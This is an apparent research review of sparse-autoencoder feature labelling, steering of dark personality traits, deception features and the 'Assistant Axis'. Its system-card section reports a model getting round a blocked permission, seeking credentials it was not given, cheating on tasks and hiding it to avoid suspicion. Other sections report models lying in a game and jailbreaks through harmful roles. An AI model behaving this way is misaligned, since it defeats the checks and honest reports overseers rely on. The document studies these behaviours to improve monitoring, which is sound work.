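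Only about 1,000 labels, or 0.3 per cent, scored at least 0.8. OpenAI also warns in its summary of the work that the labels describe how a neuron's activity correlates with the input and leave out what the neuron does to the output. A neuron that is active on full stops could be signalling that the next word needs a capital letter, or counting sentences.

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, adapted the method to SAEs.

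1. They ran a model and its SAE on 10 million tokens of web text and recorded where each feature was active.
2. They showed Llama 3.1 70B 40 excerpts of 32 tokens for each feature, with the active tokens marked and their strengths listed, and it wrote a label. This costs about $200 per million features.
3. They gave the label to a scoring model, which used it to classify a mixture of excerpts on which the feature was active and excerpts on which it was not.

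The scoring model can test a label in two ways. In detection, it decides whether the feature is active anywhere in an excerpt. In fuzzing, it sees excerpts with some tokens marked and decides whether the feature is active on them. A label that gives the right word but the wrong context can score well on fuzzing and worse on detection. When people rated 81 labels, their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing scores, 0.60 with simulation scores and 0.59 with detection scores.

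High scores on these tests are easy to misread, because half the excerpts in a typical test activate the feature, compared with fewer than 1 in 10,000 in ordinary text. A label that fits 95 per cent of the excerpts that activate a feature and 1 per cent of all the others would be right 97 per cent of the time in such a test. But in ordinary text, if 1 excerpt in 10,000 activates the feature, only about 1 per cent of the excerpts that fit the label would activate it.

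### Why the top examples mislead

A label can be too broad or too narrow. The research group EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word 'stop'" is too broad because it also covers many texts on which the feature is inactive, while "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow because it leaves out "stop" after "won't".

Many labels are based only on the texts that activate a feature most strongly. Paulo and colleagues found that such labels were specific and good at ruling out text that doesn't activate the feature, but often missed weaker activations. Labels based on examples from the full range of activation strengths covered more cases, though some were too vague to be useful. A test that uses only the strongest examples cannot show that a label misses weaker activations.

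Labels based only on a feature's strongest activations can mislead in the study of traits, because everyday answers may activate the feature only weakly. For example, a feature might be most active on torture scenes and weakly active on harsh reviews, firm refusals and boxing reports. A labelling model given only the torture scenes would call it "cruelty". If fine-tuning then makes the feature slightly more active in a model's answers, the model may only have become blunter.

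Some features do not activate even on texts that match their labels. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature that Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, had labelled as web development instructions. Texts written to match the label did not activate the feature, and *SAEExplainer* shows that it responded to the programming language Dart instead. Another feature was labelled as third-person singular verbs but was active on the word "Hates" in film titles.

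Different methods can also give the same feature unrelated labels. Neuronpedia lists two labels for feature 46776 at layer 7 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Gemini 2.0 Flash, using the strongest activations, labelled it "blog posts". GPT-5, using tokens paired with their activation strengths, described it as instructions to adopt a persona, such as imitating a character's voice and staying in character. Both the method and the labelling model differed, so it is unclear which caused the disagreement. Both labels could be partly right if many of the texts ask for a blog post in someone else's voice. But a researcher who searched only Gemini's labels for roleplay would have missed the feature.

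### Labels from promoted words

The words that a feature promotes are another source of labels. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, computed them directly from the feature's decoder direction $d_i$:

$$w = W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(d_i)$$

Here $W_U$ is the matrix that turns the model's last activation into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and LayerNorm is the rescaling step just before it. The highest entries of $w$ correspond to the tokens that the feature promotes most, and a language model summarises these tokens in a label. A second method amplifies the feature on 32 random prompts and records which tokens' scores change most.

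Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a feature that was active on texts about business competition and promoted words about war. Only together do the two descriptions suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". They also compared labels based on activating texts with labels based on promoted words for 100 features of Gemma 2. The two labels were similar for 41 per cent of the features and had no clear relation for 13 per cent. For the rest, the labels described complementary aspects of the feature, or the label based on promoted words described a more general version of the same concept.

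They then tested which labels predicted the effects of steering. A judge model received a label and three sets of texts, one produced by steering with the labelled feature and two by steering with other features, and tried to pick the set that matched the label. Guessing at random would be right 33 per cent of the time. For residual-stream features in Gemma 2 2B, the judge was right about 49 per cent of the time with labels based on the texts that activate a feature, and 57 per cent with labels based on the words it promotes. Labels from activating texts were better for predicting which inputs would activate a feature, and combining the two sources worked best overall.

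Promoted words are less useful for features without a characteristic vocabulary. Callous advice about a lost wallet can use the same words as kind advice. The most promoted tokens on Neuronpedia for the feature with the conflicting labels include "Psych", "viruses" and "Planned", which fit neither blog posts nor personas.

### Detecting violence and acting violently

A feature that activates on text about violence does not necessarily make a model violent. A model has to recognise violence in news reports, war histories, threats and requests it should refuse, and later layers may use that signal to write a condolence message or a refusal. Someone who labels the feature only from the texts that activate it cannot tell these uses from a disposition to harm people.

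*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) treats a label as two claims, that a neuron is active on a concept and that it affects how the model uses that concept. It tested both for GPT-4's labels of GPT-2 neurons. According to a later summary in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026), even the neurons with the most confident labels had little causal effect of the kind described.

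SAE features have the same problem. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* also scored features on how well the texts that activate them match the words they promote. Features with high scores were relatively ineffective for steering, even when they looked relevant. Paulo and colleagues found a slight negative correlation between how well a label predicted a feature's activity and how well another label could explain its effects. For example, one feature in Gemma 2 9B made the model write words about reputation, but the inputs that activated it had no simple pattern.

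### Labels from steering

The direct solution is to label a feature by what steering it changes. *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh et al., 2026) does this for features of Gemma-3-4B that distinguish its default assistant from the characters it plays. Its labelling procedure, steerinterp, uses the language model Qwen-3.7 Max as a judge.

Danilov and colleagues steered with each feature on 12 prompts: four about the assistant's identity, four that assigned a role and four that asked for a story. For each prompt, they added and subtracted the feature at twice its peak strength and generated three answers in each direction, which gave 72 steered texts per feature. The judge saw these texts and 36 unsteered ones, three per prompt. It grouped the steered texts by the six combinations of prompt type and steering direction, described the most consistent change in each group and listed the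 texts that showed it. Danilov and colleagues kept a feature only if at least 10 of the 12 texts in at least two groups showed the effect. They then inspected the results and chose the final label themselves.

A human annotator checked the judge on a sample of 191 texts from 25 features. For each, the annotator read the judge's description, an unsteered text and the steered text, and decided whether the effect was present. With the results weighted for how the texts were sampled, the annotator confirmed the effect in 90 per cent of the texts the judge had marked as showing it, and the judge had marked 98 per cent of the texts in which the annotator found it. A second annotator agreed with the first on 93 per cent of texts (a kappa of 0.85, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). But both annotators were checking for an effect the judge had already described, so the test does not show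 whether they would have written the same description themselves.

A consistent effect also need not be specific to a feature. Danilov and colleagues put 50 random directions per layer through the same procedure, and 72 per cent passed the consistency requirement at layer 9, 60 per cent at layer 17 and 40 per cent at layer 22. Of the random directions that passed, 69 to 85 per cent had effects that were hard to classify because they were consistent in too few of the six groups, compared with only 21 to 26 per cent of the real features that passed. None of the random directions brought out the assistant's characteristic behaviour, but this is weak evidence of a difference, because even at the rate of the real features only three or four would have done so.

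Testing a feature at only one steering strength can also produce an incomplete label. In Qwen3-1.7B, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen studied a feature labelled "AI self-disclaimer" because it was most active on statements such as a model's explanation that it is an AI. Without steering, 87.5 per cent of answers to questions about the model's identity contained a disclaimer. Strengthening the feature eventually lowered this to zero. At an intermediate strength, the model replaced the disclaimer with the voice of a contemplative philosopher, although only a minority of these answers were fully coherent. The change was cleaner in Gemma 2 2B, where subtracting a similar feature made the model speak as "we".

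Three Qwen features were labelled as philosophy of mind, AI self-disclaimer and wonder about the cosmos. Suppressing any one of them left instructions for changing a tyre intact, but suppressing all three together often reduced such instructions to sentence structures filled with placeholder words. A strict detector found this pattern in 7 of 72 answers, compared with 6 of 2,400 when random directions distorted the activations by the same amount. The three features evidently share a role that their labels don't describe.

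### Splitting and absorption

Even a perfect labelling method can describe only the features an SAE has learned. When an SAE splits one concept into several features, each label covers part of the concept, and ablating one feature may leave others that produce the same behaviour. For this reason, Danilov and colleagues relied on steering rather than ablation. They also assumed that each underlying feature was split into two or three, so they kept features active in as few as 40 per cent of samples.

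Absorption is harder to notice. A general feature stays inactive in some cases where its concept is present, because a more specific feature already includes it. Suppose that a passage about gaslighting has an activation of $m + g$, where $m$ is a direction for manipulation in general and $g$ one for gaslighting in particular, both of length 1 and at right angles. An SAE can rebuild it with two features of strength 1, or with one gaslighting feature in the direction $(m + g)/\sqrt2$:

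$$m + g \;=\; \sqrt2 \cdot \frac{m + g}{\sqrt2}$$

Both solutions reconstruct equally well, but the second lowers the sum of the strengths from 2 to 1.41 and the number of active features from 2 to 1. Training rewards both reductions. The "manipulation" feature is then inactive on a gaslighting passage, and someone monitoring it would wrongly conclude that the passage contains no manipulation.

*A is for Absorption* (2024) measured both splitting and absorption using features for the first letters of words, where the right answer is always known. It tested for splitting by measuring how much better two features identified a letter than one. In one of Google's SAEs for Gemma, a second feature helped a lot for L but hardly at all for N. Absorption was more common in SAEs with more features and in those that allowed fewer to be active at once. Absorption would be much harder to find in features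 for behavioural traits, because the right answer isn't known in advance.

### Different seeds and training texts

The features an SAE learns also depend on the seed, the random numbers used to start its training. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with about 131,000 features on one part of Llama 3 8B, changing only the seed. Only 30 per cent of the features were shared. They concluded that an SAE usefully divides up the activations rather than giving a complete list of the features a model uses.

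The other 70 per cent may matter less than the features that reappear across seeds. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found that the recurring features contributed most to reconstructing activations and preserving the model's predictions. Most of the unstable ones responded to rare details of wording and had little effect individually. In a synthetic test, however, SAEs with different seeds found the same multi-dimensional subspace but divided it into different features. If a trait occupies such a subspace, one SAE might give "callous" and "theatrical" features while another gives two mixtures of them. The labels would then depend on the seed even though both SAEs had found the same subspace.

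The features an SAE finds also depend on the texts it was trained on. A May 2025 study that looked for misaligned personas in Llama and Qwen used SAEs trained on a mixture that was about 30 per cent chat data. In a comparison of several mixtures in Llama, SAEs trained on web text and similar data without chats revealed far fewer features relevant to misalignment. An SAE may therefore lack a "manipulation" feature because of its training data, even if the model represents manipulation.

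A feature can also seem absent because no text in the dataset used for labelling activates it. In some Gemma 2 SAEs, up to 29 per cent of features were "dead" in this sense. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took a sample of these and used the words each feature promotes to write new prompts, which activated 62 per cent of the sampled features in the residual stream.

A plausible label does not prove that the SAE has found something the model uses. *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026) summarises experiments in which SAEs with random features scored about as well as fully trained ones on tests of interpretability, classification and causal editing. In other work, SAEs trained on language models with random weights produced features that looked about as interpretable as those from trained models. However, Paulo and colleagues found that the effects of steering with real SAE features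 were easier to explain than those of steering with random features, especially when the steering was strong. Comparing features with random controls is therefore more informative than judging whether their labels are plausible.

### Deception features in models that lie

In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested whether features labelled "deception" are active when a model lies. They adapted the board game *Secret Hitler*. The model reads an invented record of earlier rounds in which it is secretly the leader of the fascist side. The other players ask which side it is on, and it will probably lose if it tells the truth. All 38 models lied at least once, although some played as few as two games.

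In the SAE for a Gemma model, features labelled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation" and "falsehoods in political speech" were inactive during most of the lies. Only one of the expected features, "secrecy in interactions", was reliably active, and it may have been responding to the secret roles in the game. DeLeeuw and colleagues then turned more than 100 deception-related features up and down in Llama 3.3 70B while it played a version of the game about snails and slugs. As leader of the slugs, the model still claimed to be a snail. By contrast, turning down a feature for bananas stopped the model from mentioning bananas.

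One explanation is that the labels came from texts about deception, such as novels and political news, which have little in common with a model telling a lie. Splitting could also explain why adjusting individual features had no effect. Another possibility is that the model represents a lie in a game as a good move. DeLeeuw and colleagues describe their results as preliminary. The experiment shows that searching for the word "deception" can miss the relevant features, but it doesn't show that the SAE has no such features.

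A second experiment ignored labels and compared average feature strengths in a model's responses to 149 prompts about insider trading. The averages distinguished responses that made the illegal trade from refusals. However, the features that differed most had labels such as "quantity fields in structured data" and "trade execution code patterns". These features may have detected that one group of responses placed orders, which is a difference in content and not necessarily in honesty.

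### Labelled features in Claude Mythos Preview

Developers already use labelled features to examine their most capable models. Anthropic's April 2026 system card (a safety and capability report) for Claude Mythos Preview includes a white-box analysis, which examines the model's internal activations as well as its answers. Anthropic used contrasting pairs of texts to find SAE features for concepts such as deception and unsafe behaviour, then flagged training transcripts on which one of these features reached the top 1 per cent of its usual range. The features also responded when the model was only reading about a concept or writing fiction about it, so Anthropic discarded groups of transcripts where this had happened.

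In one flagged transcript, the model had to delete some files but lacked the tool to do so because of a bug, so it emptied them instead. A feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active while it considered this workaround. Anthropic took this as a sign that the model represented the workaround as morally wrong. The label is weak evidence for that, since the same feature might be active on apologies or minor departures from instructions.

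Anthropic was more cautious about a case where the model worked around a blocked permission setting. Features for policy violations and secrecy were active, but a second tool, which translates activations into sentences, suggested that the model considered the workaround legitimate. Anthropic concluded that the features reflected the act of getting around a check, not a belief that doing so was wrong.

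A feature's label may not predict what happens when the feature is strengthened. One feature, labelled "unsafe and risky code", was active when an early version of the model searched a computer's memory for login credentials it had not been given. Subtracting the feature reduced this behaviour, as the label would suggest, because the model used ordinary means instead. But strengthening it also reduced the behaviour, because the model called the task unsafe and refused. In some other settings, moderate strengthening made misconduct more common, and further strengthening led mostly to refusals. Anthropic's explanation is that the feature represents both the risky act and disapproval of it.

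Anthropic also reports that the ten emotion vectors most similar to this feature were all negative and intense, led by "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged". This is much weaker evidence for the double role than the steering results. The highest cosines were only 0.13, so each of these vectors accounts for less than 2 per cent of the feature's squared length. The ten matches are also not independent evidence, because vectors for similar emotions tend to resemble each other.

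The effects of features also changed during training, so a label that researchers have checked on one version of a model may be wrong for the next. Anthropic found no clear relation between a feature's causal effect and how much its activity had shifted.

### Emotions or situations?

The emotion vectors also have a labelling problem. Anthropic built them much as one would build a trait vector, by contrasting activations on stories about characters who feel different emotions. Steering towards "peaceful" or "relaxed" made the model deliberate less and take more destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission. Steering towards frustration or paranoia had the opposite effect. Elsewhere in the system card, however, activation on a "desperation" vector rises before the model cheats on a task it cannot solve, and falls once it finds a shortcut.

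*Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) argues that these findings are in tension, since negative emotion appears to prevent one kind of misconduct and lead to another. The vectors may represent states that work like emotions and cause the behaviour. Peiris prefers another explanation, in which the model represents situations, such as having few options left or being watched, and the emotion vectors pick up only the part of a situation that people describe in emotional words. This would explain why the vector for "perfectionist", a personality trait, had the same effect as the one for paranoia. It would also fit an earlier experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which steering towards desperation increased cheating but the model's writing showed no sign of it.

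The two findings are compatible because deleting files and cheating on tests are different behaviours that could have different emotional causes. Peiris objects that this makes the emotional account hard to falsify, but an account that can name a new situation for every result is also hard to falsify. The proposed test is more useful. The system card describes two episodes of the model covering up what it had done. In one, it accidentally saw the answer to a task and then widened its stated margin of error to avoid suspicion. Anthropic reports SAE features for these episodes, including "avoiding suspicion", but no emotion vectors, and the reverse for the cheating episodes.

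Peiris suggests applying both methods to the same episodes. If the emotion vectors stayed flat during a cover-up while the concealment features were active, monitoring emotions would miss this kind of misconduct. Researchers would still need to steer with the concealment features to test whether they cause the misconduct.

### What a label needs

The evidence a label needs depends on the claim it has to support. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), an audit of SAE features, distinguishes four levels of evidence.

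| Evidence | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The feature's direction has a high cosine with a known direction | The decoder direction is right | Whether the feature is ever active |
| The feature is active when the concept is present | It responds to the concept | Whether it also responds to other things |
| Ablating the feature specifically affects detection of the concept | It can be used to monitor the concept | What steering does, and whether the result holds on new kinds of text |
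| Steering with the feature specifically changes the concept | It can be used to control the concept | Whether its activity is a good detector |

The first two checks take little work, but neither is enough to support a claim about behaviour. Researchers also have to distinguish how a model behaves from what it writes about. For a feature labelled "manipulation", they would need to test the feature on conversations in which the model manipulates someone without mentioning manipulation, and on others in which it honestly explains how manipulators work. They would then steer the model with the feature on everyday questions, in both directions and at several strengths, and compare the results with those from random vectors of the same length. The label describes something about the model's behaviour if the model starts to pressure users who ask for help with a budget, but the feature represents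 a topic if the model only brings up abusive relationships more often.

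## Manipulation without deception in a Dark Triad experiment

Labels can mislead, so results may depend on how researchers choose the features they steer. *Qwen-Scope* distinguishes two main approaches. Researchers can search the labels for a word such as "narcissistic", or use contrastive discovery to find features whose activity differs between answers with and without the trait. Berg and Lulla (2026), in *Exploitation Without Deception*, tried both in Llama-3.3-70B. They report that only the contrastive features changed the model's behaviour, making it exploitative but not deceptive.

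The experiment was about the Dark Triad, three personality traits that psychologists often study together. Machiavellianism is strategic manipulation for personal gain, narcissism is grandiosity and a sense of entitlement, and psychopathy is a lack of empathy together with impulsive antisocial behaviour. *Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs* (2026) includes lying in its definition of Machiavellianism, so it would be surprising if a model became more Machiavellian but no more deceptive.

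### Two sets of three features

For the contrastive set, Berg and Lulla took 140 statements from four questionnaires about the three traits. The model responded to each one in two or three sentences, once as a "deeply Machiavellian person" and once as a kind and ethical one. Short answers such as "I strongly agree" had not produced a useful contrast. The top three features for the dark answers had the labels "manipulation and control", "disregard for societal expectations" and "acting without consequences". When the researchers repeated the search with 15 scenarios they had written, the manipulation feature came first again, but only two of the top five features were the same.

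The other set came from a search of the feature labels for "Machiavellian", "narcissistic" and "threats", which found the features labelled "Machiavellian concepts", "narcissistic" and "threats". The two sets did not overlap, but this depended on the search words. A search for "manipulation" would probably have found the top contrastive feature.

Berg and Lulla steered with each set at a strength of 0.4 and compared the results with those from a prompt that told the model to be Machiavellian. The table gives the average scores over five runs. Self-report is a 27-item questionnaire, and the new scenarios are 12 short situations that they wrote for the experiment. Both use a scale from 1 to 5, with higher scores being darker. The last two columns give the percentage of moral dilemmas in which the model endorsed a harmful act. The first covers dilemmas where the act would achieve little, and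 the second covers those where it would prevent something worse.

| Condition | Self-report | New scenarios | Harm, little benefit | Harm, large benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 2.56 | 1.38 | 20 | 20 |
| Contrastive features, 0.2 | 2.72 | 1.60 | 18 | 40 |
| Contrastive features, 0.4 | 3.31 | 2.15 | 48 | 50 |
| Contrastive features, −0.4 | 2.51 | 1.33 | 40 | 36 |
| Label-search features, 0.4 | 2.96 | 1.33 | 46 | 56 |
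| Machiavellian prompt | 4.66 | 4.83 | 40 | 50 |

Both feature sets raised self-reported dark traits, but only the contrastive set raised scores on the new scenarios. Berg and Lulla conclude that features found by label search may change what a model reports about itself without changing what it does. The moral dilemma results do not fit this conclusion, because the label-search features increased endorsement of harm about as much as the contrastive ones did. They also raised callousness on an empathy questionnaire from 1.77 to 3.00.

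Steering away from the dark features made the model endorse more harm too, which suggests that part of the increase comes from disturbing the model in any direction. Narcissism similarly rose by 0.36 points when the researchers added the contrastive features and by about 0.44 when they subtracted them. The researchers did not steer with random features, which would have shown how much of these increases comes from general disturbance.

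The comparison also favoured the contrastive set. Berg and Lulla chose the number of features and the strength by trying several combinations on the self-report and scenario tests, and the scores from these trials match those of the contrastive features. They then used the same setting for the label-search features, which might have needed a different one.

Despite these objections, the experiment supports a narrower conclusion that the two sets of features had clearly different effects on the 12 scenarios at the same strength, even though all six labels sound antisocial or at least unconventional. The difference remained in a second round with less random variation in the answers, where the scores were 2.06 and 1.33. A researcher who had tried only the label-search features might have concluded that features cannot change such answers.

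### Self-report and behaviour

The distinction between self-report and behaviour is less sharp than it sounds. In both tests, the model answered with a single digit after being told it was taking a personality questionnaire. In the scenarios, it rated what it would do but never had to act. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) reports that models' self-reported traits do not consistently predict their behaviour in other tasks, and their ratings of imaginary situations may not either.

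Longer answers might also turn out differently, because a one-digit answer leaves the model no room to correct itself. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) found in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* that Llama-3.3-70B sometimes corrects itself while researchers are still steering it off topic. In 3.8 per cent of cases it explicitly started again, with words such as "wait, that's not right".

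### Effect sizes above 10

Berg and Lulla give the effect of the contrastive features on the scenarios as $d = 10.62$. Cohen's $d$ is the difference between two means divided by their pooled standard deviation, and psychologists usually call 0.8 a large effect. With the rounded figures from the paper, the calculation is

$$d = \frac{2.15 - 1.38}{\sqrt{(0.05^2 + 0.09^2)/2}} \approx 10.6$$

The value is so high because the denominator is how much the average score varied when the same model answered the same 12 questions five times, and the answers hardly varied. The Machiavellian prompt has a $d$ of 107 for the same reason. These figures show that the result is repeatable on these questions, but they are weak evidence of how large the effect is or whether it would hold for other questions.

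Steering raised the score on the scale itself by 0.77 points, which is 22 per cent of the gap between the unsteered model and the prompted one. Four scenarios account for about three quarters of the rise. Scores rose from 2 to 4 for reporting a colleague's error for personal advantage and for claiming credit for a team's work. They rose to 3.6 for letting a useful misunderstanding persist and to 3.4 for retaliating after a public insult.

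The empathy results are also less clear-cut than the paper's summary suggests. The summary describes the steered model as having intact cognitive empathy, the ability to recognise other people's emotions. Its cognitive empathy score fell from 3.92 to 3.50, while callousness rose from 1.77 to 3.73. This resembles the pattern in people with dark traits, who tend to understand emotions without sharing them. But subtracting the features raised cognitive empathy to 4.42, so the features seem to affect it.

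### Three features with different profiles

Berg and Lulla also steered with each contrastive feature alone, at the same strength.

| Feature | New scenarios | Harm, little benefit | Harm, large benefit | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation and control | 1.57 | 30 | 36 | More exploitation, but no more aggression or callousness |
| Disregard for societal expectations | 1.72 | 20 | 30 | Stronger endorsement of harm the model already accepted |
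| Acting without consequences | 1.70 | 36 | 50 | More retaliation, and more willingness to ignore bullying |

These profiles are some evidence against a single antisocial direction. If all three features acted through one quantity, a feature that raised the scenario scores more than another did should also raise the endorsement of harm at least as much as the other did. Instead, the disregard feature had a larger effect than the manipulation feature on the scenarios and a smaller one on the dilemmas. However, each group contained only ten dilemmas, so a gap of 10 percentage points amounts to one dilemma.

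Goodfire's *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* describes many features in an SAE for this model that precisely distinguish types of behaviour. Goodfire had not yet verified that these features had distinct effects. The profiles here suggest that some do, but we would again need to test random features to see how much profiles differ by chance.

The three features' combined gain on the scenarios was reported as 0.77, less than the 0.85 sum of their separate gains (0.19, 0.34 and 0.32). This contradicts the paper's statement that the combined effect exceeded the sum of the separate effects, which would mean that the features reinforce each other.

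Some answers may still depend on a combination of features. The score for letting a misunderstanding persist stayed near its starting point when any one feature was steered, and reached 3.6 when all three were. But steering three features together is also stronger than steering one. If their directions are equally long and perpendicular, their sum is $\sqrt3$, or about 1.7, times as long as each. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen measured a ratio of 1.91 for their three Qwen features, which were not quite perpendicular, so they compared joint steering with a single feature at twice the strength. A similar comparison here would steer each feature alone at a strength of about 0.7.

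### Was deception unaffected?

The evidence on deception comes from two of the 12 scenarios and a separate game. In one scenario, the model could let a colleague take the blame, and in the other it could hide a car's defect from a buyer. Both scored 1, the lowest possible score, with and without steering. A score at the minimum can hide a real change, just as agreement rates near 100 per cent can in sycophancy tests.

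However, scores on the two deception scenarios can rise. The Machiavellian prompt's average of 4.83 corresponds to 58 points out of 60, so the two scores must have totalled at least 8 out of 10. The score on another scenario, about ignoring bullying, also started at 1 and rose to 2 with a single feature. So the result is some evidence that deception was harder to produce at this strength, but it may not hold at a slightly higher one. In Goodfire's demonstration, a feature for talking like a pirate added only a little pirate speech at 0.4 but changed the style completely at around 0.5. Comparing the probabilities of all five digits would reveal shifts too small to change the answer.

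The game provides much weaker evidence. The model saw how much it and another player would receive under options A and B, and then told the other player which option was better for them. It gave the same answers in every condition, even when the prompt told it to manipulate others for personal gain. When Berg and Lulla swapped the payoffs, the model still recommended option B. Whether its message counted as a lie therefore depended on how they had arranged the payoffs, so the game did not measure the model's willingness to deceive.

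Some of the behaviour that did increase was also deceptive. Berg and Lulla classed letting a useful misunderstanding persist as exploitation and claiming credit for a team's work as grandiosity. In one moral dilemma, steering made the model willing to hide a sexually transmitted disease from a partner. If letting a colleague take the blame counts as deception, these seem to count too. The split between exploitation and deception depends partly on how the researchers sorted the questions.

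### Deception in related experiments

Berg and Lulla suggest that safety training may have made deception especially resistant to steering. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) provides evidence against this from Llama-3.1-70B, an earlier model of the same size. Luikham computed difference-in-means vectors for making up facts and for leaving them out, using examples in which the prompt told the model to deceive or be honest. Adding the fabrication vector raised the model's fabrication score from 0 to 78 out of 100, despite prompts telling it to be honest. In situations with only an incentive to deceive, the score rose from 6 to 85.

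Subtracting the same vector turned 97 per cent of the fabricated answers in those situations into honest ones, compared with 35 per cent for random vectors. Berg and Lulla never steered with deception features, so their results show at most that three other features do not cause deception.

Fine-tuning models on dark traits can also make them lie more. Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, trained seven models, including Llama-3.3-70B, to give the most extreme answers on the same questionnaires. The models then played a version of the game with three opportunities to gain by lying. Across the seven models, the average number of lies rose from 1.03 in the original models to 1.44 after training on all three traits, and to 1.62 after training on narcissism alone. Llama may have changed less than the average.

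In the same study, training on any one of the three traits raised the scores for all three, which suggests that they have something in common. The questionnaire used to measure them shared no items with the training data. Psychopathy scores rose most each time, by 1.70 points after training on Machiavellianism, 1.42 after psychopathy and 1.20 after narcissism, but they also started lowest and so had the most room to rise. As with emergent misalignment, the traits could share a component and still have separate features.

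Features with "deception" in their labels have produced conflicting results in Llama-3.3-70B. In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) told the model to focus on its own focusing and then asked whether it was conscious. It answered yes in 96 per cent of trials when they suppressed two to four deception and roleplay features together, and in 16 per cent when they amplified those features. Its score on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, was 0.44 with suppression and 0.20 with amplification.

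Berg and colleagues take this as a sign that the features may affect honesty in general. But the gap could exist because amplifying the features made the model less accurate, rather than because suppressing them made it more honest, and a wrong answer about a common misconception isn't necessarily a lie. One of the features, "tactical deception and misdirection methods", was among those that failed to stop the model from lying in DeLeeuw and colleagues' game experiments. That makes it a poor candidate for a general honesty control, even though it affects claims about consciousness.

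Researchers can also choose features by their effects instead of by their labels or activity. *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (2026) did this with transcoders, relatives of SAEs that predict a layer's output from its input. It kept 112 features that changed whether a model revealed a secret key. This guarantees that the features affect the test result, but the test counted every answer that withheld the key as deceptive, including an open refusal.

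To show that exploitation and deception are separate, researchers would need one feature that increases exploitation but not lying, and another that increases lying but not exploitation. They would also need a game in which the model's message depends on the payoffs, and, as a control, random features that steer the model equally strongly.

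## Roleplay, tone and the default Assistant

A model told to be Machiavellian also plays a character, and so departs from the helpful persona that chat training makes its default. A vector built from its answers may therefore represent manipulativeness, the act of playing a character, the character's way of speaking, or all three. To separate these, researchers need to know how models represent roles and tone in general.

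### One axis for 275 roles

*The Assistant Axis* uses a single direction to describe how far a model is from its default persona, the Assistant. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4 list 275 roles, including a consultant, a bard, a ghost and a hive. They gave Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B five system prompts for each role and asked 240 questions under each prompt. A judge model separated answers that fully played the role from those in which the model still called itself an AI. The researchers then averaged the activations over a group of answers to get a role vector.

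They then used principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The first component was similar in all three models. Evaluators, reviewers and consultants were at one end, and bards, ghosts and bohemians were at the other. The Assistant was almost at the edge of the range on this component, but well inside the range on the next nine.

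To measure this difference directly, the researchers subtracted the average of the $n$ fully played roles from the average for the Assistant on the same questions:

$$v = \bar h_{\text{Assistant}} - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{r=1}^{n} \bar h_r$$

This is the Assistant Axis. At the middle layer, its cosine similarity with the first component was above 0.71 in each model, so projecting either direction onto the other preserves more than half of its squared length.

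The researchers tested the axis on 50 roles close to the Assistant, such as lawyer and debugger, which models usually play while still describing themselves as AIs. Steering away from the Assistant made the models more likely to stop identifying as AIs. Qwen tended to present itself as human, in one case as an economist born in São Paulo. Gemma more often adopted nonhuman characters, and Llama adopted both kinds about equally. With stronger steering, Llama and Gemma wrote mystical, theatrical prose, so the axis affects tone as well as identity.

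It also affects safety. Jailbreaks that ask a model to play a harmful character succeeded 65 to 89 per cent of the time, and steering towards the Assistant lowered this rate. The researchers also tried activation capping, which sets a minimum $\tau$ for the activation's component along the axis:

$$h' = h - \min(h \cdot \hat v - \tau,\; 0)\,\hat v$$

The formula raises the component to $\tau$ if it is lower and otherwise leaves it unchanged. Capping several layers at once in Qwen and Llama cut harmful answers by nearly 60 per cent without reducing performance on four tests of ability. The researchers chose the best of many settings using these same tests, so the true benefit may be somewhat smaller.

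Much of the axis seems to come from pretraining. When the researchers ran Gemma's role answers through the version without chat training, the first three components had cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with the chat model's. Steering that version towards the Assistant made it complete "My job is to" with more supportive and professional roles and fewer religious ones.

### What the axis leaves out

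It took 4 components to account for 70 per cent of the variation between roles in Gemma, 8 in Qwen and 19 in Llama. The first component alone therefore explains less than 70 per cent in every model. In about 19,000 ordinary chat answers, the components of this role space together accounted for only 19 to 34 per cent of the variation in activations. The rest probably reflects content and syntax.

These percentages depend on the list of roles. A list with fewer roles such as ghost and leviathan might have had a different first component. The later components differ between models. In Qwen and Llama, the second runs from collectives, such as a swarm, to individuals, such as a teenager, but in Gemma it runs from informal to systematic roles. In *Where is the Mind?*, a philosophical study of which parts of a language model could count as minds, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) read these results as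 evidence for a persona space with several dimensions.

Harmful behaviour is more likely when a model is further from the Assistant, but the kind of character also matters, so one dimension is not enough. The roles of angel and demon are about equally far from the Assistant, but a model playing a demon gives more harmful answers. Across 2,750 combinations of role and opening question, a model's position on the axis had a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52 with how often it then answered harmful requests, which explains only 15 to 27 per cent of the variation.

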